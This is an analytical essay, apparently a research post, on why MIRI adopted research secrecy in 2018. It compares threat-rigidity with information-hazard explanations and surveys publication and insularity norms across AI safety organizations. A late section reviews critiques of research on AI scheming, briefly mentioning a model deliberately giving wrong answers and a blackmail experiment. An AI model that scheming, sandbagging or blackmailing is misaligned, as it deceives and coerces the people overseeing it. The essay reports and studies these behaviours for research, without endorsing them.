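Others in the discussion thought the rule was normal. Armed forces and intelligence agencies routinely tell staff only what they need to know, even within small teams, because every additional person is another possible leak. It also makes sense to set up such rules before anyone has a dangerous secret, since afterwards may be too late. Taylor replied that the rule protected very little, because it concealed only who had a secret project, and nobody could learn how to build an AI system from that. Staff could have said that they were working on something secret without saying what. This is a fair criticism of the rule, but she went on to infer that its real purpose might be to dominate people by isolating them. A badly designed rule is not much evidence for that, particularly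 if tired researchers improvised it during an argument about privacy.

Internal secrecy also seems inconsistent with the 2018 announcement, in which Soares presented the freedom to share ideas inside MIRI as one of the policy's main benefits. MIRI may have relaxed its internal rules by 2018, or people may have shared ideas freely within a project but not between projects. If it did relax them, the 2018 policy made MIRI more closed to outsiders but more open among its staff than it had been in Taylor's last months.

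### Who decided what to release

Threat-rigidity predicts that leaders will take decisions away from their staff. Soares did not say in 2018 who would make the "explicit decision" to release a result. He came closest in a footnote about the closed retreats, which said ideas would stay private except perhaps after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with the active support of everyone involved. That would give each participant a veto, which is nearly the opposite of control by one leader. A lot would still go unpublished, since one worried person could block publication.

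Other evidence suggests some flexibility. One researcher and MIRI discussed the policy and agreed to exempt that person's entire research agenda. Someone replied that a programme should be public, without much bureaucracy, if all its researchers thought it obviously should be. Soares recalled that in 2017, privacy depended on what each project's leader wanted. This is closer to agreement among colleagues than to the domination that De Schryver associates with threat-rigidity.

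Some evidence points the other way. If Taylor is right, only one executive could see which projects overlapped, which would have given him considerable influence over who worked with whom. A researcher who later worked with Soares recalled that keeping his ideas private was a condition of doing so. The researcher then corrected this, saying that Soares had demanded it in only a couple of cases, but that in practice the team preferred to ask for his input. The researcher thought they should have shared more.

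Central control may also have been part of a deliberate plan. Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* lists what a trustworthy project to build human-level AI would need, including a trustworthy chain of command over the project's intellectual property and "research closure", the ability to keep that property within a trusted group by default. Someone who holds this view would concentrate control over research even when calm. Neither Soares nor Taylor says who approved publications at MIRI before 2017, so it is unclear whether control over publication moved up the hierarchy at all.

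### The policy against the five marks

The order of events fits threat-rigidity. MIRI's leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner, secret projects multiplied at about the same time, and the formal policy followed in 2018. In her testimony, Taylor directly connects the shorter timelines to the secrecy. But the threat was that MIRI wouldn't finish its work in time, and in 2018 Soares sounded hopeful that it would. He thought it "very possible" that MIRI would clear up enough confusion before it was too late, and called 2018 an unusually easy time to look for a theory of alignment. Even allowing for some salesmanship, this sounds at least as much like an organization pursuing an opportunity as one under threat.

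Whether MIRI fell back on a familiar response depends on how one describes the 2018 policy. MIRI had published papers and talked to outsiders, so closing most of its research was a clear departure. But it had long been cautious about publishing. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quotes in the announcement, said that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure its work on logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a way of assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and Salamon noted that it involved no practical engineering at all. MIRI had taken similar care over an earlier theory of how an agent should make decisions. The 2018 policy extended this caution to most of MIRI's research. The research itself was partly new, since MIRI was now hiring engineers to write software, whereas it had previously relied on an unusual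 kind of mathematician.

The danger MIRI feared has not passed, so there has been no fair test of whether MIRI would relax the policy once it did. Soares expected that MIRI's findings would eventually have to reach the people building AI, but he thought the delays could be very long and set no date for reviewing the policy.

The evidence is mixed on the most important question, whether MIRI listened less. It expected less feedback on its own work, and it encouraged researchers to worry less about making their ideas persuasive or easy to defend. Soares seemed to have lost patience with some of his audience. He wrote that people who had read MIRI's papers often deeply misunderstood its motives, and concluded that they weren't getting much from his explanations. Such misunderstandings can be informative, because they may come from a gap in the argument as well as from careless reading. But MIRI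 had taken six interns and thirty summer fellows that year. Soares also recommended the safety teams at Berkeley, OpenAI and DeepMind by name, and offered to fund or help find funding for good new ideas unrelated to MIRI's own agenda.

Taylor's claim that MIRI discouraged her from talking to its critics is the most direct evidence of information restriction. Soares, in his reply to *Occupational Infohazards*, did not recall doing this. He had told her that he lacked intellectual respect for some of the people she talked to, but that she needn't follow his example. He admitted that his openness "may have been taken as discouragement", given that he was her employer. An organization could plausibly hear less from its critics this way without anyone intending it, but this case concerns one employee and a handful of outsiders. A count of the visitors, collaborators and outside reviewers MIRI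 had in 2016 and in 2019 would be much better evidence than either person's memory.

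## Dangerous information as the reason for secrecy

MIRI may have kept its results private because it feared, as it said at the time, that some of them might help somebody build dangerous AI. If that fear was reasonable, it is enough to explain the secrecy without a theory about how people behave under stress.

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gave the standard definition. An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, listed more than thirty kinds, down to the risk of learning how a film ends. Four of them are relevant to AI research:

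- **Data hazard:** specific details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- **Idea hazard:** a general idea is enough for a capable developer, such as the idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb.
- **Attention hazard:** the information is already public, but someone points out how potent it is.
- **Development hazard:** progress in a field gives people new powers that turn out to be harmful. Bostrom's example is the basic physics that made the atomic bomb possible.

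MIRI feared mainly that its mathematics posed a development hazard. An expert can judge from a pathogen's sequence whether it is dangerous, but it is hard to predict what a better theory of reasoning will lead to.

Bostrom thought the best response to an information hazard was often to carry on as though it didn't exist, because the benefits of information can far outweigh the harm. He also warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and quoted Arthur Kantrowitz's observation that access to secrets gives insiders status and power.

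### The argument for withholding alignment research

The case for withholding has four premises:

1. An insight about alignment may also help people build more powerful AI.
2. It is hard to foresee which insights will do so.
3. Nobody can take back a published result.
4. Waiting keeps the options open.

The best evidence that safety insights can advance capabilities comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of an AI system produce its answers. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examines two papers on new designs for AI systems that drew on interpretability findings. It concludes that the papers probably won't bring powerful AI much closer, but that they show there is some basis for the concern that interpretability research can advance capabilities.

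Against this, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a 2023 post that collected several researchers' opinions, found very few capability gains that depended on interpretability work. Most advances had come from broad insights and trial and error. The post adds that interpretability may have been too weak to help anyone yet, and that better tools would probably help both safety and capabilities. One contributor, Stephen Casper, pointed out that making a system easier to interpret often makes it worse at its task.

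MIRI's own theories looked even less useful to developers. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares said that machine-learning researchers weren't using logical induction and weren't supposed to, because its purpose was to make the subject less confusing. He worried about what might follow five or ten years later, so he treated many insights as potentially relevant to capabilities "until proven harmless".

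That standard is very hard to meet. If nobody can foresee where an insight leads, nobody can prove it harmless, and a temporary delay can become permanent. The benefits are uncertain too, since an unpublished idea might have helped a safety researcher in a way MIRI didn't anticipate. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who contributed to the 2023 post, thought that tracing indirect effects was too hard and too paralysing to be worthwhile. He preferred to ask whether a result would directly help someone doing capabilities research.

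As a compromise, the post recommends that researchers first show work with high capabilities potential to a few trusted people and publish the rest widely. This requires only a rough ranking of results by danger, which seems achievable. But the post also warns that a few publishing decisions probably account for most of the impact, so five harmless publications are weak evidence that a major sixth one would be safe.

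Publication is hard to undo. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with humanity's long-term future, lists this among the reasons for caution in its summary of the literature on information hazards. It also recommends asking how many other people already know the information or soon will. If another group is going to publish the same result next year, staying silent delays its release by only a year. By this test MIRI had a fairly good case for secrecy, since so few people worked on its kind of mathematics.

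Publication can also help people defend against a danger. When someone discloses a software flaw, the maker can fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, found that AI researchers had borrowed ideas about disclosure from computer security, where disclosure often favours defence, and warned that this cannot be assumed for AI. They conclude that the balance varies by field, which counts against both publishing everything automatically and withholding everything.

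Soares wanted to keep MIRI's options open so that it could decide later which findings to develop and whom to tell, such as the general public or only other closed safety groups. He acknowledged that the later MIRI released a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering it. A long enough delay is as irreversible as publication, because an alignment result is useless if it comes out after the system it was meant for.

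This is why it matters so much how soon powerful AI will arrive. If it is near, the first premise is weaker, as Soares conceded, and there is less time to use any options that secrecy has preserved. Two of the four premises therefore weaken as AI gets closer, yet MIRI became more secretive after its leaders came to expect AI sooner. Soares's concession applies less to MIRI's newer programme, which involved writing software and might have produced something developers could use quickly.

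Instead of publishing risky research or keeping it secret, an organization can choose not to do it. Bostrom lists investing less in certain discoveries as one response to a hazard, and Casper and Nanda thought that research too risky to publish was often not worth doing. MIRI could hardly accept this, since it thought its research had a real chance of helping humanity survive.

### The unilateralist's curse

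A careful, well-meaning group can still be part of a system that releases too much information. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows how this happens when several parties can each take an action alone. The action goes ahead if even one of them favours it, so the most optimistic party decides.

Suppose five independent groups discover the same result, and publishing it would do harm. Each group wants what is best for everyone but has a 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41%. With ten groups, it would be about 65%.

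In the paper, these mistakes come from errors in estimating an action's value. Each party's estimate is the true value *V* plus a random error, and a party acts if its estimate is above zero. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that one party wrongly approves a harmful action is *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), and the chance that at least one of *N* parties does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the 10% in the example corresponds to a true value of about −1.3. Less harmful releases are easier to misjudge. At a true value of −1, the chance that at least one of four groups makes a mistaken release is about 50%.

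Bostrom and colleagues discuss several remedies. If the five groups in the example decided by majority vote, at least three would have to make the same mistake for the result to be released, and the chance of release would fall below 1%. Groups that can't communicate can each demand a larger margin of safety. In one version of the model, each of four parties should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. A group following this rule would sometimes withhold a result it thought was probably safe, which could look like irrational fear to outsiders.

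The 41% figure depends on assumptions that may not hold for MIRI:

- **Several groups have the result.** If only MIRI has it, the chance of a mistaken release is 10%.
- **Their errors are independent.** Researchers who read the same forums and trust the same people will tend to make the same mistakes. If their judgments always agreed, the chance would again be 10%.
- **They act on their own first impressions.** *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that people are wrong to think of the curse as a flaw that affects all agents, since agents who allow for it can largely avoid it.
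- **The release is harmful.** If it is beneficial, having several groups able to publish makes it more likely that somebody will.

The curse also limits what one organization can achieve alone. If one of the five groups decided never to publish, the chance of a release would fall only from 41% to 34%. MIRI's silence could prevent a release only if few others had the same ideas or if those who had them also kept quiet.

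Giving everyone a veto protects against one reckless person, but it creates the opposite problem of letting one overcautious person keep a safe result secret. Suppose a result is safe to publish, but each of five people has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. If all five must agree, there is a 41% chance that the result stays secret. MIRI's closed retreats, where sharing an idea might require everyone's active support, had this weakness.

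History does not clearly favour caution either. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as a hard case for their principle. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this admission to argue against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have had other pressures toward conformity that the curse helped to offset. Both replies are plausible, but neither shows that AI researchers today publish too much.

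### Conjecture's written policy

Conjecture, an alignment start-up, turned these concerns into detailed rules and published them. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* covers information that could speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and explicitly excludes information that would merely embarrass the company. Examples of what it covers include code or techniques that train AI systems faster. The policy also covers Conjecture's interest in a technique someone else has already published, which is an attention hazard in Bostrom's terms.

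Staff label each project with one of three levels:

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to make it more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named people on a written list | Every project member and the coordinator agree to make it private. |
| Private | Certain groups, such as the company or another alignment organization | Every project member agrees to make it public, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders. |
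| Public | Anyone | Nothing further, but Conjecture assumes it can't reverse the decision. |

The "appointed infohazard coordinator", named only as Connor, has access to every secret and private project. He and the project leader choose the secrecy level for new work. Anyone can ask to start a project in secret, and Connor must justify a refusal. He can also veto adding a person to a secret project, even if the whole team wants that person. Anyone who deliberately leaks information is dismissed, including senior managers. Connor normally decides whether a leak was deliberate, but a colleague takes over if he is accused.

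Conjecture justified secrecy between colleagues with the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 21%. At 99% each, it is 74%. The policy therefore tells staff to share secrets only with people who need them. But someone on a secret project may say that such a project exists. Taylor thought MIRI should have given its staff this option.

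Conjecture said it published the policy partly to encourage accountability: "shame on us if we break this principle". It also hoped that organizations with similar rules would find it easier to trust one another, and that readers would suggest improvements. Publication lets outsiders criticize the rules, but they can't easily check whether Conjecture follows them, because that would require seeing the secret projects. The consultation with trusted outsiders is a better safeguard, although Conjecture was still recruiting them. The four candidates it named, including Yudkowsky, were all prominent in alignment research, so they might tend to make the same mistakes.

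The policy gives one person a lot of control, as threat-rigidity would predict, and Conjecture was alarmed, writing that human-level AI was not many years away. But the policy also requires outside advice and a quarterly review by all staff, and Conjecture consulted researchers at several other organizations while drafting it. Before the policy, Conjecture had only informal discussions, so it is unclear whether the policy took control away from anybody.

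Conjecture's alarm about timing was also more consistent with its secrecy than MIRI's alarm was with MIRI's secrecy. A technique for training existing systems faster is most dangerous when those systems are already close to human level, but an abstract theory that takes a decade to apply is less dangerous then, because there may be too little time to apply it.

In the policy, Conjecture acknowledged that secrecy is emotionally hard on people. Its staff were mostly young immigrants who did much of their socializing with colleagues, and a large part of that was talking about projects. Conjecture considered giving secret teams a trusted person for emotional support, who would know the outline of the work but not the details. It also wrote that it should by default avoid employing people who found secrets hard to keep, and that the emotional toll was "well aligned with reality". An organization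 that selects staff this way may lose some of the people most likely to object to unnecessary secrets.

### Alarmed organizations that publish

METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research all work on serious risks from advanced AI, but they publish much of what they do. This suggests that alarm alone is not enough to make an organization as secretive as MIRI.

METR describes its purpose as informing the public about the risks and abilities of advanced AI. In 2026 it published an investigation of the hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face, and an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. But METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR. The most restricted level covers information about unreleased models, including what they can do and which company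 made them. Only the researchers directly involved have access, and they use codenames. METR shares its own methods and test tasks more widely among its staff, and eventually publishes much of this work.

METR's strictest rules mostly protect what AI companies have told it in confidence. Without these rules, METR would presumably lose access to unreleased models. This kind of secrecy has little to do with dangerous ideas or frightened leaders, although details of a powerful unreleased model could also be hazardous.

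People at the same organization had considered the risk of speeding up AI and still favoured openness. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, which discusses the work of ARC Evals (now METR), argues that sharing what AI systems can do significantly reduces risk, even if it attracts more investment. The argument covers test results and even some details of how to build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), when those details are hard to separate from the results. The disagreement with MIRI is about whether sharing reduces risk more than it adds to it by speeding up AI, and people who are equally afraid can disagree about that.

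Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, combines alarm with openness even more visibly. According to a September 2026 post on its blog, its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the US Senate that tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse and urged action before AI systems learn to hide deception. In an early statement of its security norms, Apollo acknowledged that its own plans carried risks and invited feedback on how it handled them. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes publishing norms alongside security rules, as part of protecting Apollo's scientific integrity.

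I found less evidence about Redwood. Transformer describes it as aiming for something like academic freedom at a faster pace, without the commercial pressures of industry. Conjecture's policy also uses Redwood as an example of a group that might be told about a private project. Redwood could publish its own research and still keep another organization's secrets.

These organizations show that alarm does not always lead to secrecy, but they are an imperfect comparison for MIRI. A test that reveals deception has to reach companies and governments to be useful, and it usually helps developers less than a new theory of intelligence might. The dangerous-information explanation would therefore predict these organizations' openness. Their openness is harder to reconcile with a simple version of threat-rigidity in which frightened organizations always become secretive, although the original theory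 concerns the information an organization takes in more than the information it releases.

### Secrecy to protect products and reputations

AI companies also have reason to be secretive because openness can cost them money. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) recounts a Financial Times report from April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The company wanted to stop competitors benefiting from its research. The changes also reportedly made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in its products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and wanted its teams to keep contributing to research elsewhere.

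The embargo's length suggests a competitive purpose. Six months is a useful lead over a competitor in a fast-moving industry, but it would do little to contain an insight that might be dangerous for years. Soares, by contrast, expected that some of MIRI's results might need very long delays.

The stricter rules may have made it harder for DeepMind to keep researchers. Nolan cites figures from Zeki Data showing that DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki suggested that the publication rules had weakened DeepMind's appeal. Current and former staff gave other reasons for the recent departures, including large cash offers from rivals, frustration over Google's place in the AI race and falling morale.

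Former OpenAI staff describe pressure over what their findings would imply about AI. One told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. Another said that publication review influenced which projects people were willing to start, since there was little point in spending months on something the company might not clear. Such pressure can distort research even if the company never rejects a paper.

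Economists at OpenAI had similar complaints. Tom Cunningham left in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. The account comes from Wired, whose four anonymous sources said OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. OpenAI said it had only expanded the team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

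Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leaders on readiness for human-level AI, wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* (October 2024) that some publishing constraints were reasonable in industry, and that he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy. But he wrote that people were by then examining the company's publications from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. He left partly to publish more freely.

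These accounts suggest that OpenAI's review was stricter about findings that could hurt the company. Research on job losses would hardly help anyone build a dangerous AI system, so information hazards are a poor explanation for holding it back. Companies may well have hazardous results, but outsiders have little reason to accept danger as the explanation for secrecy when the same review process also protects the company's image.

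### Danger or alarm?

If dangerous information explains MIRI's secrecy, whether MIRI withheld a result should depend on the result's content. If threat-rigidity explains it, MIRI should become more secretive when its leaders become more alarmed, even about results no more dangerous than those it used to publish.

MIRI's 2018 rule fits the first pattern only loosely, because it usually required a specific safety benefit before a result could be published, even if the result seemed harmless. This makes sense if nobody can tell which results are harmless, but it means the fact that MIRI withheld a result is almost no evidence that the result was dangerous. MIRI's decision to exempt one researcher's entire agenda is more informative, because it suggests that people did consider the content of the research.

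The timing fits the second pattern better, because MIRI became more secretive as its leaders came to expect AI sooner. But MIRI's research changed at about the same time, and the new engineering work may have been more hazardous than the old mathematics. Comparing similar results from before and after 2017 would be more useful than counting the papers MIRI published.

Fear of information hazards can also cut people off from advice, which makes it harder to interpret evidence about whether MIRI listened to outsiders. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* describes this problem among effective altruists working on biological threats. Even estimating how likely a catastrophe is can count as hazardous, and advocates can't fully explain their policy proposals to outsiders. An organization could therefore receive less criticism without becoming rigid in the sense of the 1981 theory. Threat-rigidity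 would be more likely if the organization also ignored criticism of work it had already published, since there would be no secret to protect.

MIRI could settle much of this by letting a few outside reviewers read a sample of its unpublished results in confidence, much as METR's researchers examine unreleased models. The reviewers would rate how much each of these results, along with some published ones, could help capabilities research, without knowing when MIRI produced them. Clearly higher danger ratings for the unpublished results would support MIRI's explanation. If the unpublished results were about as harmless as the published ones, and differed mainly in dating from after 2017, alarm would be the better explanation. Since MIRI has closed its technical research programme, a review would no longer distract its researchers from urgent work.

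## Insularity: hiring, social ties and outside review

Secrecy and insularity don't always occur together. An organization can publish all its results and still be insular, while a weapons laboratory that releases none of its reports may recruit from every good physics department in the country. MIRI's 2018 publication policy is therefore weak evidence about how open MIRI was to new people or to criticism.

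Insularity is easier to check in three parts:

| Part | What to count | Innocent reason for a high count |
|---|---|---|
| Where recruits come from | New staff who already knew someone there | Few other people have the skills. |
| Whom researchers talk to | Co-authors and visitors from the same circle | Specialists need other specialists. |
| Who judges their work | Results that only colleagues and friends have assessed | Nobody else understands the subject yet. |

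The innocent reasons are all forms of ordinary specialization. Knot theorists mostly write papers with other knot theorists, but a mathematician can get a job or a good review in knot theory without believing that knots matter to humanity's future. A field is insular when sharing its members' outlook, or being friends with them, helps people in ways that expertise alone would not. AI safety seems to meet that description. Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, writes that the community habitually favours people who already worry about AI risk, for both jobs and grants. Ngo worked at OpenAI and wrote as a sympathetic critic.

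### What studies of the field found

In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied four places where people in AI safety form and spread their beliefs: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. According to an abstract on the website of CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, members of the community have spread through companies, universities and policy organizations, so their ideas keep reaching people outside the community.

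Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, interviewed Ahmed about the work. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had noticed a tight cluster of people with these interests at AI events. She and her colleagues began the study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field. She was also curious about how outsiders came in. Some computer science professors took grants that freed them from a term's teaching, without looking into what the donor wanted. Other people told her that they didn't agree with all of effective altruism's ideas but liked the community.

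The study describes one community without comparing it with others. Most research fields have forums, career advice and prizes, so the study can't show that AI safety is more closed than, for example, climate modelling. Its own review was unusual. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power, and the issue's editors told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. They did this because earlier reviewers had objected to papers that criticized the computing community. That motive is reasonable, but it is much like that of an AI safety researcher who posts on LessWrong because ordinary reviewers don't take the subject seriously.

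People inside the field make similar complaints. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked whether the community had made any big mistakes. Eight said it was too insular, though they had different things in mind:

- Two thought safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies present harms such as discrimination. Adam Gleave, who founded the research nonprofit FAR.AI, pointed out that stopping a language model from saying toxic things is a good test of alignment methods.
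- Two wanted more contact with universities, because work that appears only on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum gets less review.
- Two said that people trained in computing and mathematics undervalue other disciplines. Gillian Hadfield's example was the assumption that "human values" are a fixed list everyone can agree on, whereas social scientists see values as something people produce by dealing with one another.
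- Two objected to jargon such as "p(doom)", the probability of a catastrophe, which can put off newcomers.

Most of these complaints concern whom researchers talk to. The closest to a complaint about recruitment came from Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the protest group PauseAI. She suspected that the rationalists (the community around LessWrong) had deliberately kept to themselves to avoid working with people they considered stupid, and she remembered insiders lamenting that too many such people were now arriving. If she is right, part of the insularity came from a preference about whom to work with and can be explained without any threat.

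Ajeya Cotra argued that secrecy is a sign of poor results, because secret work gets little criticism and people with impressive results are tempted to share them. MIRI had already conceded that secrecy reduced feedback. But the argument about temptation is weak in MIRI's case, since a more impressive result would have given MIRI more reason to fear misuse.

McLean warned readers not to give these findings much weight. He chose people partly for their seniority and varied opinions, and partly because he could reach them easily. He did not raise every topic with everyone, so the other nine did not necessarily think the field was open enough. Many of his interviewees criticized MIRI, but nobody from MIRI took part, although he asked several people there.

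In the one large quantitative study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that dealt with AI safety or AI ethics. They used keywords to classify each author, then examined co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields, compared with the roughly 50% expected if people had chosen co-authors regardless of field.

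The 83.1% is less striking than it looks, because the calculation seems to leave out collaborations by the 51% of researchers who had worked on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations stay within safety and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations stay within ethics. Let *a* be the number of collaborations within safety, *b* the number within ethics and *c* the number between the two. If *a*/(*a* + *c*) is 73.5% and *b*/(*b* + *c*) is 68.2%, then (*a* + *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*) is the reported 83.1%, which leaves no room for collaborations involving people who worked on both. So the study found that people who work only on safety seldom write with people who work only on ethics, which could simply reflect specialization.

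Some of the other gaps are modest. Five steps from co-author to co-author lead from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher in 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. They also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure is still 52.9% with shuffled labels. Most of that dependence on a few people therefore probably comes from the general shape of co-author networks. The study leaves out forum posts and unpublished papers, so it misses the researchers most likely to be insular.

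Transformer's article on insularity reports impressions and gives no counts. Its reporter thought it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues and lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. Transformer's main funder also funds much of the field, but that conflict of interest would encourage gentle coverage, so it is little reason to doubt a critical article.

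### Avoiding peer review

According to Transformer, the Montreal professor David Krueger wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities tended to give him three reasons for not publishing in ordinary machine-learning venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they didn't know how to write that kind of paper, and that they were too busy with other things and nobody wanted to do it.

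Wanting to talk only to one's own colleagues is insular, since it assumes that outsiders have nothing useful to add. Not knowing how to write a conference paper is a lack of training, which a university co-author could fix. Being too busy to write papers might come from alarm. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in the rest of the world.

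Fear of advanced AI can reduce outside review by leading people to decide that review takes too long, but a calm person could make the same decision. Machine-learning researchers who aren't alarmed also avoid slow review. They post papers online before any journal or conference has accepted them, and many don't trust the reviewers. So many overworked reviewers have used ChatGPT to write their reviews that ICML, a major machine-learning conference, added a long statement condemning the practice.

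A paper that circulates on social media among machine-learning researchers reaches many people who don't care whether its author is right about extinction, while the people who comment on a LessWrong post mostly share its author's outlook. One result, according to Transformer, is that researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignored mainstream venues and kept reinventing existing methods.

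A more serious danger is that a whole line of research goes wrong without anyone noticing. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, raises this concern about studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers don't want. It compares these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Other researchers reported similar feats. Then Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and analysed the results statistically. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realizing it. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs long, nearly all requests for an orange. Funders withdrew after Terrace published.

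Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in research on scheming, including reliance on striking anecdotes and missing control conditions. In one study, a model gave wrong answers after the researchers told it to, which may show only that models follow instructions. As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main studies they reviewed had been through formal peer review. They added that most of the papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors in a tight-knit community, which created a risk of groupthink. They wanted better methods because they took the danger of scheming seriously, and they did not argue that it was impossible.

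The paper comparing AI safety research with ape research did not count how many authors the safety papers shared, or compare the figure with other new fields, so groupthink remains a plausible risk that nobody has measured. The ape comparison also weakens the case for threat-rigidity. The ape researchers were fond of chimpanzees, not frightened of them, and hoped for a great discovery, yet they still fooled themselves. Strong hopes and a lack of sceptical colleagues are enough to produce this kind of mistake.

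A researcher who had worked on four of the papers under criticism replied on LessWrong and was glad that someone had written the critique. The researcher agreed that claims about how often models misbehave need proper controls, but argued that a single example can be enough for other purposes, such as disproving a claim that a model always follows its rules. The researcher firmly rejected the complaint about describing models as if they had beliefs and desires, and denied that researchers had played down how artificial their blackmail experiment was. If threat-rigidity were at work, we would expect people to ignore or dismiss a critique like this, and at least one person at the centre of the field did neither. A better test is whether later experiments used the controls that Summerfield and colleagues asked for.

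### How MIRI found and judged its researchers

MIRI's mathematical work needed people who shared its research taste, its sense of which confusing questions were worth years of effort. Taste is hard to judge from a CV, so MIRI relied heavily on meeting people and working with them. In 2018 it said it could relax its requirements for fit because its newer programme had more use for engineers. In its review of that year, MIRI wrote that the new directions required skills "a lot easier to hire for". It wanted to "grow big and grow fast", with ten new research staff by the end of 2019. By the time of the review it had added three, including Edward Kmett, a well-known developer in the programming language Haskell.

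It looked for the rest mainly through events and internships:

- **Workshops for computer scientists.** MIRI ran eight in 2018 and paid all the participants' expenses. One participant joined the staff, four became interns and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. Several others went to different safety organizations.
- **A summer programme with CFAR.** More than 170 people applied for 30 places, up from 50 applicants for 20 places in 2017.
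- **Research internships.** Nine interns stayed for an average of two and a half months, at a cost of roughly $170,000 more than MIRI had budgeted. MIRI hoped to hire three of them.

Workshops are a sensible way to meet strangers, and more than three times as many people applied to the summer programme as in the year before, but workshops also filter candidates. Participants at the computer scientists' workshops learned about AI risk, MIRI's own research and CFAR's techniques for clearer thinking before MIRI considered hiring them, and anyone who disliked this material could choose not to apply. MIRI did not report how many participants were already LessWrong readers or friends of the staff, so it is unclear whether this was a wide search or a well-funded search of the same circle.

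MIRI's researchers did talk to people outside the organization. An intern and a staff researcher wrote a paper with three outside collaborators on how a trained AI system might develop goals of its own. MIRI's interns held a workshop with interns from Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, and MIRI presented logical induction to economic theorists. It also used a $150,000 grant to help people retrain for alignment work, and one of the two recipients took a job elsewhere, at the Partnership on AI. Most of these contacts already cared about AI safety, though the economists were the clearest exception.

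Outside judgment was scarcer. Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's work on agent foundations, predicted how much public progress it would make in 2018 in each of five areas, and later graded the results himself. On a scale where 1 meant limited progress and 3 meant modest progress, he had expected a 3 both for decision theory and for work on how an agent can model a world that contains it, but gave them a 2 and a 1 respectively. No area did better than he had predicted. These are honest grades, and few research groups publish anything like them. But someone who shares a project's assumptions can only grade progress within them, so somebody else had to judge whether agent foundations was worth doing at all. MIRI's researchers also did well in the AI Alignment Prize, where Garrabrant took first place in the first round and second place in the second. That recognition came from other people in the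 same field, and Ahmed and colleagues identified prize competitions as one of four places where the community reinforced its own beliefs.

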